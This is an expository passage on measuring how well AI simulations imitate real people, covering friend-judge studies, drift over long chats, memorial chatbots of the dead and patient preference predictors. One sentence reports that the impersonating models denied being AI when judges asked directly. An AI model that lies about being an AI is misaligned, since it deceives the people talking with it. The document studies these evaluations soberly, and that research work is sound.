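All three intervals include 50%, so none of these results is distinguishable from guessing. The first row is the most surprising because it might mean that friends can barely recognize each other in ten minutes of text, but the rules made recognition hard. Players forfeited the prize for a round if they asked personal questions unrelated to the topic, so a judge couldn't identify a friend by asking about, for example, last year's birthday present.

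The two rows with the simulation are also hard to compare with each other. The friends had read the simulation's messages in an earlier round before they met the real author, and half of them had spent that round imitating him. The author also had to answer two chats at once, which might have made him seem less like himself, while a separate copy of the simulation handled each chat.

### What counts as a perfect score

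A simulation passed in 44% of chats in *IMPersona* and in 7 of the 20 rounds against the author (35%) in another study, but the first simulation is not necessarily better, because the score a perfect simulation would get depends on the test. In *IMPersona*, it would score about 70%, since judges accepted the real person that often. If judges had to choose between the person and the simulation, it would score 50%. If friends ranked replies, they would put it first as often as the real reply, and that rate depends on the number and quality of the other candidates.

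The two scores can be put on the same scale with signal detection theory, a standard way of modeling such judgments. Suppose that each chat leaves the judge with an impression of how much the partner sounded like the person. Impressions of the real person and of the simulation vary along two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

*d′* = *z*(0.7053) − *z*(0.4444) = 0.54 + 0.14 = 0.68,

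where *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A judge who meets both partners and picks one should then be right with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ reverses *z*. This gives 68%. The author's friends were right in 65% of rounds. The close agreement may be a coincidence, given the different people, models and rules and the wide interval around the 65%. But it shows that scores of 44% and 35% could come from likenesses of much the same quality.

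Beating a friend's imitation is a weaker achievement than matching the person, because a simulation can beat a poor mimic every time and still be easy to tell from the person. Wellyanto and colleagues treat beating an imitator, beating the real person and being indistinguishable from the real person as three separate claims.

*Identity from the Outside* proposes a score that applies only to the last of these. For a choice between two partners, the judge's advantage is

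advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|,

and the simulation's score is 1 minus the advantage. Accuracy of 65% gives an advantage of 0.30 and a score of 0.70. The vertical bars, which remove any minus sign, matter when judges are wrong more often than chance. If they pick the simulation over the real sister 80% of the time, their accuracy is 20% and their advantage is 0.60. They can tell the two apart quite well but have the labels the wrong way round, so the simulation must differ from her in some way that they like.

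### When judges prefer the simulation

This reversal has happened with judges who know the target person only from public life, or hardly at all. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) used answers from *Question Time*, a British television program in which a panel answers audience questions. Half the panelists were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors. GPT-4 Turbo impersonated 112 of them and answered the same questions, using only the opening paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article. In June 2024, 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that any came from an AI.

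Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The effect was large when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both together. They gave lower ratings to real answers attributed to the wrong panelist, so they were paying some attention to who was speaking. But an answer that fits what the public expects of a politician can still differ from what the politician thinks. The researchers examined 50 pairs in which participants had judged the content to be different, and in 13 the imitation took a different position from the real speaker.

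In another 14 of those pairs, only the imitation answered the question. Real politicians dodge questions, lose their thread and say "I think" a lot, whereas GPT-4 Turbo stayed on topic and rarely used phrases like that. Participants rewarded the tidier answers, or at least did not penalize them. A simulation of a public figure could therefore drift toward the helpful, orderly manner of the default assistant and seem more authentic to the public.

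Experts can also prefer an imitation. In an early study, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett and the model answered the same ten philosophical questions, and judges tried to pick his answer from a set of five. The 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

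In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel says the model arguably expressed Dennett's views on one question more faithfully than Dennett did. People have off days, change their minds and try out ideas that don't fit with the rest of their work. A model trained on everything someone has published tends toward that person's typical answer, and a judge who knows the published work may be looking for that answer. Similarly, a friend who is asked which message sounds *most* like the sister could choose the model's message over a real one she wrote on an unusually formal day. It is safer to ask whether she could have written each message, and to include enough of her real messages to show how often friends reject those.

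### Who makes a good judge

In the Dennett study, readers of a philosophy blog scored 48%, nearly as high as the experts, while ordinary participants scored close to chance. Some familiarity evidently helped a lot, with further expertise adding little.

Texting a person often seems to help acquaintances recognize a simulation more than being close to the person does. Shi and colleagues asked judges how close they were to the person, how often they texted that person and how much they had used AI. Texting frequency and experience with AI predicted who would spot the simulation, but closeness did not. Even friends and siblings had trouble if they rarely texted the person. A mother who phones her daughter every Sunday may therefore be a worse judge of the daughter's messages than a colleague who texts the daughter every day.

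The human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game don't establish how closeness affects judges' accuracy. In the group whose members were closest, the judges were wrong in all three rounds, but in the next two closest groups they were right in all six. Knowing someone well may help a friend imitate them as much as it helps another friend detect the imitation. With only ten groups, the pattern could also be due to chance.

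Most of the judges in *IMPersona* were computer science students in their early twenties. Their experience with AI would probably help them catch a simulation more often than the sister's aunt would, but they may be reacting to signs of a chatbot in general rather than to differences from this particular person. To separate the two, a tester can include messages from a simulation of somebody else that claims to be the sister. A judge who rejects both simulations equally often is detecting AI, not judging the likeness.

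Judgments also depend on what judges know about the test. Judges who expect an AI will mistake some real people for AIs, as they did in nearly 30% of chats in *IMPersona*. Wellyanto and colleagues concealed the AI until the end, then asked whether any player might have been one, and 14 of the 20 friends reported no suspicion. Testers comparing early and late messages should therefore tell all judges the same thing about the test.

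### What gives a simulation away

Judges' explanations can help researchers decide what to measure, although people can't always identify what influenced them. In *IMPersona*, the models that worked from instructions were too enthusiastic, however many personal details they included. The models with further training had a looser, more convincing tone but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion for no reason. Shi and colleagues suggest that real people often text in response to events outside the chat, so the models learned to jump between topics even when they had no event to respond to. Models with memory sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong.

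The judges who did best asked about the present. During a chat about a football watch party, a question about the recent Super Bowl halftime show exposed the simulation, as did questions about where the person was or what was happening nearby. Asking "Are you AI?" did not help because the models denied it. A current model with web search could look up the halftime show, but it could not find out by searching that, for example, a sister is stuck on a delayed train.

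Besides exaggerated habits, repetition and a lack of pushback, friends in the Personal Imitation Game noticed simulated messages that answered everything at once, like "a big wrap-up paragraph". Shared history also helped them recognize the real author. He mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been for a bachelor party, while the simulation was given the same exchange and didn't take up the subject. The simulation brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, which puzzled a friend who wasn't sure the author had ever been to New York.

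A longer chat gives judges more chances to notice such things, even if the simulation isn't getting worse. The table lists what one might expect of each sign. These expectations are inferences that none of the three studies tested.

| Sign | How a longer chat helps the judge | Whether the simulation should get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated habits and repetition | The judge can notice how often they occur | Possibly, if the model copies its own earlier messages |
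| Too much enthusiasm | Only a little, since it shows in the first reply | Probably, if the simulation reverts to the default assistant |
| No pushback | There are more occasions to disagree | Probably, for the same reason |
| Missing shared memories | More of them come up | Only if the model loses access to its records |
| Ignorance of current events | There are more chances to ask | Hardly within an hour, but steadily over months without new information |

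The second and third rows rely on evidence from fictional characters, whose personalities moved toward the model's ordinary one over long conversations.

Friends may give some of these signs more weight than others. *Identity from the Outside* cites research in which 248 caregivers of people with neurodegenerative disease were more likely to feel that the patient had become a different person after losing moral character than after losing memory. By analogy, the sister's friends might not mind if her simulation forgot a vacation, but might be disturbed if it became indifferent to a friend in trouble. Nobody has yet tested this with simulations.

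### Why longer chats are easier to judge

If each message from the simulated sister has a constant 2% chance of containing something the real sister would never write, the chance that at least one message gives the simulation away is 18% after 10 messages (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 55% after 40. Judges will catch the simulation about three times as often in the longer chat, even though its fidelity has not changed. A study that found more detection in hour-long chats than in ten-minute ones would therefore not have shown drift.

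Even this simple effect of length is hard to find in studies where strangers try to tell humans from machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found no significant trend in accuracy with the length of spoken dialogues. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to tell real group discussions from generated ones and also found no significant effect of length (*p* = 0.36), although the shortest discussions seemed harder to judge. Neither result rules out a modest effect. Strangers also lack the knowledge that would make a long chat useful, since they can't notice when the model leaves out a vacation or states an opinion the person has never held.

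The clearest comparison of durations also has a confound. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked with a human and a model for five minutes, then picked which was human. They chose GPT-4.5, playing an invented young person who knew internet slang, in 73% of games. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that models also passed in a later version with 15-minute games, but by a narrower margin. The researchers couldn't say whether the margin narrowed because of the longer games or the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Both studies tested whether models seemed human, and no one in the games was imitating a specific real person.

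Acquaintances might also judge newer models differently. Every model in the three studies dates from 2024 or earlier, including Qwen 2.5 7B for the ranked replies and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the Personal Imitation Game. Google has since withdrawn the version of Gemini used in that game, so nobody can repeat it with the same simulation.

### How many judgments are enough

The lead author's friends chose him over his simulation in 13 of 20 rounds. They would have had to choose him at least 15 times for a standard two-sided test to rule out guessing at the 5% level. If friends can really pick him out 65% of the time, they would reach 15 in only about a quarter of 20-round studies. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether the simulation is a good match.

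A tester can calculate the number of judgments in advance. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy *p* from guessing, the number of independent judgments needed is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)².

| True accuracy | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |

For an accuracy of 60%, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.41)², or about 1.94, and the denominator is 0.01, so the test needs about 194 judgments. If each friend makes one judgment, that requires 194 close friends, and nobody has that many. The number of available judges is also limited when relatives judge a simulation of someone who has died.

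The obvious solution is to ask each friend many times, but judgments by the same friend are not independent. Some friends are more perceptive than others, and one may have noticed a habit that the rest have missed. If *k* friends make *m* judgments each and judgments by the same friend have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 12 friends, 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the 240 judgments are worth 240/2.9, or about 83. Asking for more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 12/0.1, or 120.

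That calculation treats the 12 friends as a sample from a much larger group. If they are all the close friends the sister has, the tester may only want to know whether *these* 12 can tell. Repeated judgments are then enough, provided they cover many different conversations. A company that wants to make claims about its simulations in general should instead recruit more target persons, each with a few friends. *IMPersona* shows that this is practical, since it collected more than 1,000 conversations. Repeated judging apparently didn't turn its judges into experts, because their accuracy did not change significantly from round to round even though they learned the right answer after each chat.

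### A test of drift with friends as judges

The same approach could measure drift if friends compared excerpts from the beginning and end of long conversations. Suppose the sister and 11 other people each have several two-hour text chats with a relative, and a simulation of each person has equally long chats with the same relative. The tester cuts a ten-message excerpt from the first few minutes of each chat and another from the last few, and removes greetings, goodbyes and anything else that reveals when in the chat the messages were written.

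Other friends then see an early and a late excerpt from the same simulated chat, side by side and in random order, and choose the one more likely to be hers without knowing which came first. The excerpts are equally long, so the late one doesn't give friends more chances to notice a mistake. Any error present from the start affects both excerpts, so it should largely cancel out. If the likeness stays the same, friends will choose the early excerpt about half the time.

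Friends could still mistake a change of subject for drift, so in half the chats the brother should raise the same subjects in reverse order. Friends should also judge pairs from the sister's own chats, since she may change over two hours too.

If eight friends of each of the 12 people judged three simulated pairs each, there would be 288 judgments. If friends choose the early excerpt 60% of the time on average, but this rate varies between simulations with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, judgments about the same simulation have a correlation of about 0.02. The 288 judgments are then equivalent to 288/1.46, or 197, independent ones, just above the 194 needed. Comparing the simulated pairs with the real ones requires more, about 388 independent judgments of each kind, because both rates are then uncertain. Doubling the study to 24 people and 192 friends would be enough.

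Having friends choose between excerpts shows whether the simulation becomes less like the person, but not what it becomes instead. The tester can also have friends rate single excerpts, mixed with some from the unprompted model, and ask them what seems wrong. If friends complain about advice and enthusiasm in the late excerpts and start to confuse them with the unprompted model's, the simulation is probably reverting to the model's default style.

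Measuring drift over weeks requires a different design, in which friends keep talking to the simulation themselves. In July 2026, *Identity from the Outside* reported finding no published study of this kind. It proposes recording when each judge first detects the simulation. It also proposes varying the number of exchanges separately from the number of days, because ten thousand exchanges in a week and ten exchanges over six months test different things. Finally, it recommends giving judges separate instructions for detecting a machine, a bad imitation and a change over time.

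If 10% of the judges who are still fooled detect the simulation in each session, only 35% will still be fooled after ten sessions, even if the simulation hasn't changed. Drift would show up as a rise in that 10% rate. But the most perceptive judges drop out first, which lowers the rate and could hide the rise. Some judges should therefore first meet the simulation after it has already had weeks of conversation.

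Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a check that could run for as long as someone uses a personal agent. The software would occasionally ask a friend whether the user or the AI had written a message, and it would collect new data about the user if the friend could tell. They are concerned with "identity drift", in which the user's language changes over the years and the simulation no longer matches it. The check could reveal a sudden failure quickly, but a subtle one would take much longer to detect, since collecting 194 judgments at one a week would take almost four years.

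## When the person cannot be asked

Suppose the sister has died. Her brother still has her messages, and her friends can say whether a reply sounds like her, but nobody can ask her whether she would lend the cousin money again. The best evidence on what can replace her answer comes from medicine, where researchers have compared people's answers to single questions with their relatives' predictions. Studies of memorial chatbots rely on mourners' accounts, and none of the chatbot studies described here measured drift.

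A tester has similar problems with a patient in a coma, a historical figure and a living person who refuses to take part. The patient may recover, though perhaps with different views. The historical figure has no surviving friends, and the model has probably read most of what they published. A tester who respects the living person's refusal can use only public statements, and many private people have made almost none.

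### What a tester can still score

Death does not make everything about the sister untestable.

| What the simulation produces | Available evidence | Can a tester score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Her style | Real messages kept back from the simulation | Yes, for the people she wrote to |
| Facts about her life | Letters, photographs, official records | Yes, where a record exists |
| Opinions she expressed | Dated statements | Yes, for what she thought at the time |
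| Answers to questions she never discussed | Relatives' predictions, tests on living people | Only indirectly |
| Views on events after her death | The same | Only indirectly, and less reliably as years pass |
| Private talk that left no record | The memory of whoever was there | Hardly at all |

For the top three rows, the tester can ask the model the same questions at turn 1 and turn 40 and measure drift as they would for a living person. For the other rows, the tester needs a substitute for the person's answer, and each substitute has its own errors.

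### Writings kept back

The tester should split the person's messages by date, for example by building the simulation from everything up to September 2023 and testing it on her last six months. With a random split, if she and her brother planned a party over 30 messages, some would end up in the simulation's archive and others in the test, so the simulation could look up the answers. A date split is also closer to real use, since every new conversation takes place after the records end. But her last months may have been unusual, especially if she was ill, so the tester should also check how much the person's writing had changed by then.

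Published writing is harder to hold back for testing, because the model may have read it in training. A tester can show the model the first half of a passage and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, the passage is useless as a test, but even if it doesn't, the model may still have learned the content without the wording. The safest material is text that became public only after the model's training ended, such as newly discovered letters.

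Records also overrepresent some listeners and moods. Suppose the simulation scores 80% on the sister's messages to her brother, 70% on those to colleagues and 40% on those to her partner. If these groups make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the archive, the overall score is 75.5%. But she lived with her partner and mostly talked to him in person. If her brother accounted for 20% of her conversation, colleagues for 30% and her partner for 50%, weighting the scores by those shares would give 57%. Even that figure is accurate only if she spoke to her partner at home as she did in the few messages she sent him.

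Relatives can narrow the record further by choosing what to include. One woman interviewed by Li and Lan gave the chatbot information about her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. A test based on the same selection would not reveal the omission.

### How well relatives predict

Doctors often ask relatives to decide for patients who can't decide for themselves. Under the substituted judgment standard, the relative, or surrogate, should make the choice the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that tested this on people who could still answer. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 19,526 pairs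 of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin appointed by law.

A score of 68% is hard to interpret without a baseline. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers, compared surrogates with a simple rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward. In the scenarios where the rule applied, it was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, but knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no advantage over the rule in them, on average.

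Kappa, a common measure of agreement, makes a similar correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. They agreed in 96% of cases. But 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so they would agree about 95.1% of the time by chance (0.975² + 0.025²), and kappa is only 0.18. Patients were more divided on whether they would join a certain kind of clinical trial. On that question, agreement fell to about 49% and kappa was −0.02.

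The evidence is less clear on whether talking about these choices in advance helps. The 2006 review found no improvement. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71%, and it includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, the brother's confidence about what his sister would have wanted is weak evidence that he is right.

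*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates try to respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own, and that differences in attitudes to risk may explain some of their errors. According to research cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, relatives predict better when explicitly told to choose as the patient would. A tester should therefore ask the brother what his sister *would have said*, not what would be best. The tester should also ask for his own answer to each question, to check whether his predictions simply follow his own opinions.

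Relatives know some things about a person better than they know others. The psychologist Simine Vazire's self–other knowledge asymmetry model divides traits by whether the person, other people, both or neither can see them. It predicts that people are better judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, while others are better judges of traits on which people tend to flatter themselves, such as intelligence. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* tests the model on abilities. Studies summarized in *Believing in one's abilities* partly fit its predictions. Other people often judged someone's verbal intelligence more accurately than the person did, but the person usually better judged their own ability to understand themselves and deal with others.

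The sister's friends may therefore be good judges of whether her simulation is as witty as she was, but poor judges of whether it shares her private doubts about religion. A recording may be better evidence of everyday behavior than anyone's opinion. In *This Examined Life*, Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013) measured people's self-knowledge by comparing how they believed they typically behaved with audio recordings of their daily lives. Few people leave such recordings behind, but even a few hours of audio would show how often the sister interrupted, laughed or swore.

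### Who vouches for memorial simulations

The people who vouch for a memorial simulation are often those who built it or hoped it would work. Tangermann, in *Alan Hamel Says He's Created an AI Clone of His Deceased Wife*, reports on a simulation of the actress Suzanne Somers, who died in 2023. Its builders used hundreds of interviews and her 27 books. Hamel, her husband, said he couldn't tell it from the real Somers, but his evidence was that he knew her face after 55 years together and that the simulation had answered a few questions. He may be a good judge of whether it looks like her, but his judgment is a poor test of what it will tell her fans about their health, which is one of its intended uses.

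In *My AI Mom* (Kushner, 2025), the person was still alive to check the result. Kushner and his 92-year-old mother built a simulation of her with a company called Eternos. She recorded hours of stories about her life, and 300 phrases so that the company could copy her voice. Kushner cried when he talked to it, and a friend who had known her since his teens was astonished. But Kushner noticed that its words looked generic when written down, a little like a customer-service chat. When his mother asked what it liked to do when he visited, it listed good meals, walks and movies. She was moved, although the answer would suit almost any mother.

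The voice may largely explain why the simulation was convincing. A tester could check this by giving friends only the transcripts, mixed with things she really said. His mother also asked the simulation for her favorite piano player, and it replied that it didn't know. When the person can no longer supply the answer, that reply is much better than an invented one.

Anyone who builds such a simulation while the person is alive can prepare a real test of it. The person answers an extra set of questions, including some hard choices, and the builder seals the answers until the simulation is finished. This takes an afternoon and can't be done after the person dies. Eternos turned down two parents who wanted a simulation of their dead child, partly because it feared adding knowledge the child never had.

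Mourners' reactions depend heavily on wording. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 people each chatted for about 20 minutes with a version of someone they had lost that spoke as the dead person, and for about 20 minutes with one that spoke about them. GPT-4 drafted the replies from short descriptions the participants supplied, and a researcher lightly edited the drafts. One man's simulated stepfather had the right background but used a greeting the real one never would have, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman found that the version that spoke about her grandmother was more like the real grandmother, who used to talk at people rather than with them. The researchers hadn't known this, so the likeness was accidental.

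People may become more forgiving of a chatbot's errors the longer they use it. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, a participant expected to find a simulation ridiculous if it differed greatly from the real person. But one of Li and Lan's interviewees, who had all used their chatbots for at least a month, attributed his simulated uncle's memory lapses to old age, so the errors made the simulation seem more like his uncle. Another user said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. The brother's memory of his sister may therefore move toward the simulation, so that he doesn't notice drift. A tester should record relatives' answers before they start using the simulation, and include relatives who never use it.

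### Testing the method on living people

A tester can also apply the same method to living people and check how often the simulations are right. Suppose 40 volunteers have archives like the sister's. Their simulations answer 100 questions that the archives don't cover and match the volunteers' own answers 71% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between volunteers.

The 95% interval for the *average* is 71 ± 2.6, or about 68% to 74%. It would be a mistake to give this as the range for the sister, because one person can be much easier or harder to simulate than the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the range for one more person is

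71 ± 2.02 × 8 × √(1 + 1/40) = 71 ± 16,

or 55% to 87%. More volunteers would narrow the range for the average but hardly change the range for her.

Applying this range to the sister assumes that the method works for her as it does for people like the volunteers, on questions of the same kind. The assumption can fail if, for example, volunteers write more openly than she did, or if they write their own profiles while her brother writes hers, which gives their simulations better information. In a fair test, the volunteers' brothers would build the simulations from messages alone.

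The tester can check part of the assumption by scoring every simulation on style and recorded facts. If the sister's simulation does far worse on these than any volunteer's, the tester shouldn't carry the range over to her. A normal score makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it holds for her views on new questions.

Living volunteers can also help test how a simulation handles events that happened after its record ends. The tester could cut off each volunteer's archive at five years ago, ask the simulation about things that have happened since, and compare its answers with the volunteer's. Repeating this with cutoffs of one and three years would show how quickly the answers become unreliable as the person changes after the record ends.

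### Predicting a patient's choice

The stakes are highest when a patient's life depends on an answer that nobody can check. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Earlier researchers had proposed predicting a patient's choice from what people of similar age, gender and background choose. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own values and reasons.

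Earp and colleagues propose a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, which is a language model trained further on the patient's emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could ask it what the patient would want and how sure the patient would be.

The obvious objection to the P4 is that its predictions may be wrong. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that nobody can confirm a prediction for a patient who has already lost capacity. The patient may die, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues propose having the P4 and relatives each predict how people who can still answer would respond to hypothetical questions, including, where possible, people who are close to losing capacity. They argue that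 no method can avoid the underlying problem, so the fair comparison is with relatives, who are often wrong too.

They also cite the interview-based simulations of 1,052 Americans as about 85% accurate, and say this would be much better than most surrogates. The comparison is misleading because the 85% is normalized accuracy and the surrogates' 68% is not. Before normalization, the simulations scored 69%. The simulations and surrogates also answered different questions, so neither comparison shows which method would be better for patients.

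The closest evidence comes from other kinds of test. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time and were more accurate than the people's partners, but they did not use a language model trained on personal writing. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on choices between two treatments, but the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer, and may have been more predictable than real patients.

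Another objection is that the model could default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that depends on how the model is trained. The problem is serious because even survey simulations with full profiles gave answers closer to those the model gave with no profile than to the real people's answers. Those simulations used instructions rather than further training, so the P4 might do better.

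Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that predicting a patient's wishes with a model trained on her writing fails whether or not she left relevant evidence. If she once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read that message itself, because training would strip away who she was writing to, when, and whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model relies on what people in general want, but its answer still sounds like her. Marchegiani proposes software that searches the patient's records and shows the family her actual words, with the date and source.

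This argument is strong when one message settles the matter, but weaker when there are hundreds of weak clues. S might never have mentioned feeding tubes, yet have written often about independence, faith and an uncle's long illness. A model could combine these clues more consistently than a tired family could. But Marchegiani's retrieval tool could show the family the same passages, and they would then see how weak the evidence was. A test on living people could show which works better. It would give some relatives the retrieved passages and others the model's prediction, then compare how often each group correctly predicts the person's choice.

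Other critics point out that people present a polished version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people may do the same when they discuss their care with a doctor, and that patients should be able to exclude any source they choose. They also acknowledge that language models can sound equally sure whether or not the evidence is good, and propose that the P4 state its uncertainty. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, published in Bioethics Today, raises the concern that families and doctors could still feel morally or legally bound to follow the P4. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using preference predictors in general, but surrogates wanted to keep control of how the decision was made.

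Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the P4 draft people's instructions for future care while they are still well and can correct the draft. This would avoid much of the problem, and each correction would also show where the model was wrong about that person.

### Which version of the person

A fidelity score also depends on which version of the person the tester uses as the standard. Suppose the sister was a strict vegetarian until 2019, then ate meat, and was ill and short-tempered for her last few months. A simulation that refuses a burger would be accurate for 2018 but not for 2022.

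The easiest standard to define is the person as she was at death, and the tester can use her last messages to check the simulation against it. But her brother may not want to talk to someone in pain, and might prefer her as she was when he knew her best, perhaps in her early thirties. The builder should then use only records from those years, and the tester should ask friends who knew her then. If nobody chooses a period of her life, the simulation mixes them all, as the Dennett model may have done by learning from a whole career of writing.

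Different people also knew different versions of her. The grandmother who talked at her granddaughter may have been a good listener with her friends. If so, the granddaughter and the friends would each be right to reject a simulation based on how the other knew her. Manning and colleagues draw on an earlier list of design choices for simulations of the dead, which includes a cutoff date and whether to make several versions for different audiences.

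A third standard is the person she would have become. Some users seem to want this. One of Li and Lan's interviewees showed his simulated grandfather new photos of his village and felt that their relationship was continuing. No record can show how someone's opinions would have changed over five more years. A tester can at most use living people to estimate how much opinions usually change in that time, and report that the direction is unknown.

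The standard also depends on the simulation's purpose, so the same answer could be correct in one simulation and an error in another. Suppose a patient always refused injections because they were terrified of needles. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to ignore this fear and predict the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. A memorial simulation should keep the fear, because it was part of how the person talked and behaved.

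### Change since launch

Even when nobody knows what the sister would have said, a tester can check whether the simulation has changed since launch, but not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose the simulation rates a policy introduced after her death at 6 out of 10 at launch and 8 a year later. Its error has fallen from 3 points to 1 if she would have said 9, but risen from 1 to 3 if she would have said 5.

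The movement does limit how much fidelity can have changed. Let *p* be the rating she would have given, *s*₁ the simulation's rating at launch and *sₜ* its rating now. Then

| |*sₜ* − *p*| − |*s*₁ − *p*| | ≤ |*sₜ* − *s*₁|.

The error can't have changed by more than the rating did, which here is 2 points. If the rating hasn't changed, neither has the error, though it may have been large from the start. The same reasoning applies between turns 1 and 40 of a conversation. It assumes that *p* is fixed, so it works for the sister as she was when she died but not for the person she would have become.

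To use this check, the builder has to ask the simulation a fixed set of questions at launch and save several answers to each, because replies vary by chance. The tester repeats the questions after every model update. If the simulation remembers past conversations, the user can also change it through what they say. When one woman's chatbot didn't sound like her father, she told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Such corrections could make the chatbot more like him or more like the father she would have preferred. Testing one copy with the accumulated memories and another without them shows how much of the change comes from the user.

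### An honest report

Here is a made-up report on the simulated sister. The real sister died in March 2024, and the archive ends in September 2023. The report compares the simulation with her as she was in her last healthy year, which ended in February 2023. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| What the tester checked | Turn 1 | Turn 40 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a classifier attributes to her | 52% (43–61%) | 40% (31–49%) | Her real messages, 78%; the unprompted model, 6% |
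| 100 facts on record | 92% (85–96%) | 90% (83–94%) | The unprompted model, 20% |
| 40 opinions on record | 73% (57–84%) | 65% (50–78%) | The most common answer, 63% |
| New questions | Not testable | Not testable | Living volunteers at turn 1, 71% on average (55–87% for one person) |

The simulation gets the facts of her life right throughout the conversation, but it sounds less like her as the conversation goes on. Because the two ranges in the table overlap, the report should give a separate range for this decline, calculated from the same conversations. The test doesn't show that the simulation reproduces her opinions any better than guessing what most people think, because the range for its opinion score includes 63%, the score for such guessing.

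The held-back messages were written during her illness, so the test doesn't quite match the standard. A careful tester would instead hold back messages from the end of her healthy period, even though that leaves less material for the simulation.

The report also lists what nobody has tested: anything that happened after March 2024, her religious beliefs (which appear in only three messages), how she talked to her partner at home, and what medical care she would have wanted. The report should print the volunteers' 71% next to this list as a rough guide to how well the method works, and the builder shouldn't advertise it as her score. The software could use the list too. If her brother asks whether she would forgive the cousin for something he did last week, it could tell him that she left no answer and show him what she wrote about the cousin.
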